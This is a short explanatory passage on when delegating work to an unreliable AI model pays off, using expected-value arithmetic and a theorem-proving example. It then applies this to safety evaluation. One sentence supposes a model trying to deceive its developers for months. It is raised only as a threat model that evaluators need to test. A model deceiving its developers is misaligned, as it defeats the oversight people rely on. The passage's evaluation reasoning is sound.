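Let p be the chance that a model succeeds, V the value of a success and L the loss from an undetected mistake. Without a check, handing over the task is worth on average

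p·V − (1 − p)·L

If a check costs C and catches every mistake, the average value becomes p·V − C. Suppose a model proves 5% of the theorems it attempts, a proof is worth 100 and an undetected error costs 100. Each attempt loses 90 on average without a check, but gains 4 with a proof checker that costs 1 per attempt. A model that usually fails can therefore be very useful in mathematics, where software can discard the failures, but useless for approving payments overnight, where it has to be right every time.

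The same reasoning applies to safety risks. Someone using a model to look for security flaws can make thousands of attempts and test which ones work, so the model only needs to succeed occasionally, and the fact that it miscounts words is no reassurance. A model trying to deceive its developers for months would have to make almost no mistakes, and its ability to prove a theorem is little evidence that it could do this. To judge a particular risk, evaluators need to test whether the model can carry out the actions involved, with the tools, human help and number of attempts that would be available in practice.
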